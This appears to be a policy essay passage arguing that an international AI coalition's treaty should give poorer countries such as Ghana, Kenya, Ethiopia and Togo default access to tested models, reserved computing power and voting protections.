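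Abecassis and colleagues expect a group of countries to share models more widely than one country would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold one. Whether that is true depends on the default. Disagreement helps Ghana if outsiders receive a model unless members vote to withhold it, but it delays Ghana's access if members must first vote to share. The founding treaty should therefore give outsiders access by default to every model that has passed its safety tests, at a price no higher than members pay.

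Such sharing exists on a small scale. Dhaka Courier reports that several AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power to offer Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, free to users worldwide. Requests to Apertus may run on machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia, so no single government can easily switch it off. The model is well behind the frontier, so it is safer to give away but also less useful.

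Free models would not be enough. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite. The coalition could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for poorer countries and help pay for internet connections and training. Five percent of 500,000 chips would be 25,000, worth nearly $800 million at 2025 prices for an H100. Researchers in Nairobi could then train models for their own languages without asking a donor each time.

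The coalition should also count contributions that poorer countries can make. The Blueprint says that expert labelling produces some of the most expensive training data, and Kenyan workers already label data for American AI companies. A treaty could credit that work towards Kenya's share, valued at what the coalition would otherwise pay for it. Countries too small to join alone could share a seat, as African countries have done in the G20 through the African Union since 2023. If changing the sharing rules required two thirds of the votes, poorer members could block a change with just over one third between them.

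Countries such as Ethiopia and Togo would need treaty protection most when the coalition was under pressure. Washington might offer Japan and Germany secure access to its best models if the coalition stopped supplying countries that belonged to WAICO. The richer members would gain from accepting, but Ethiopia and Togo would lose their supply. A treaty that gave Ethiopia and Togo a vote on the offer would make it harder to accept.
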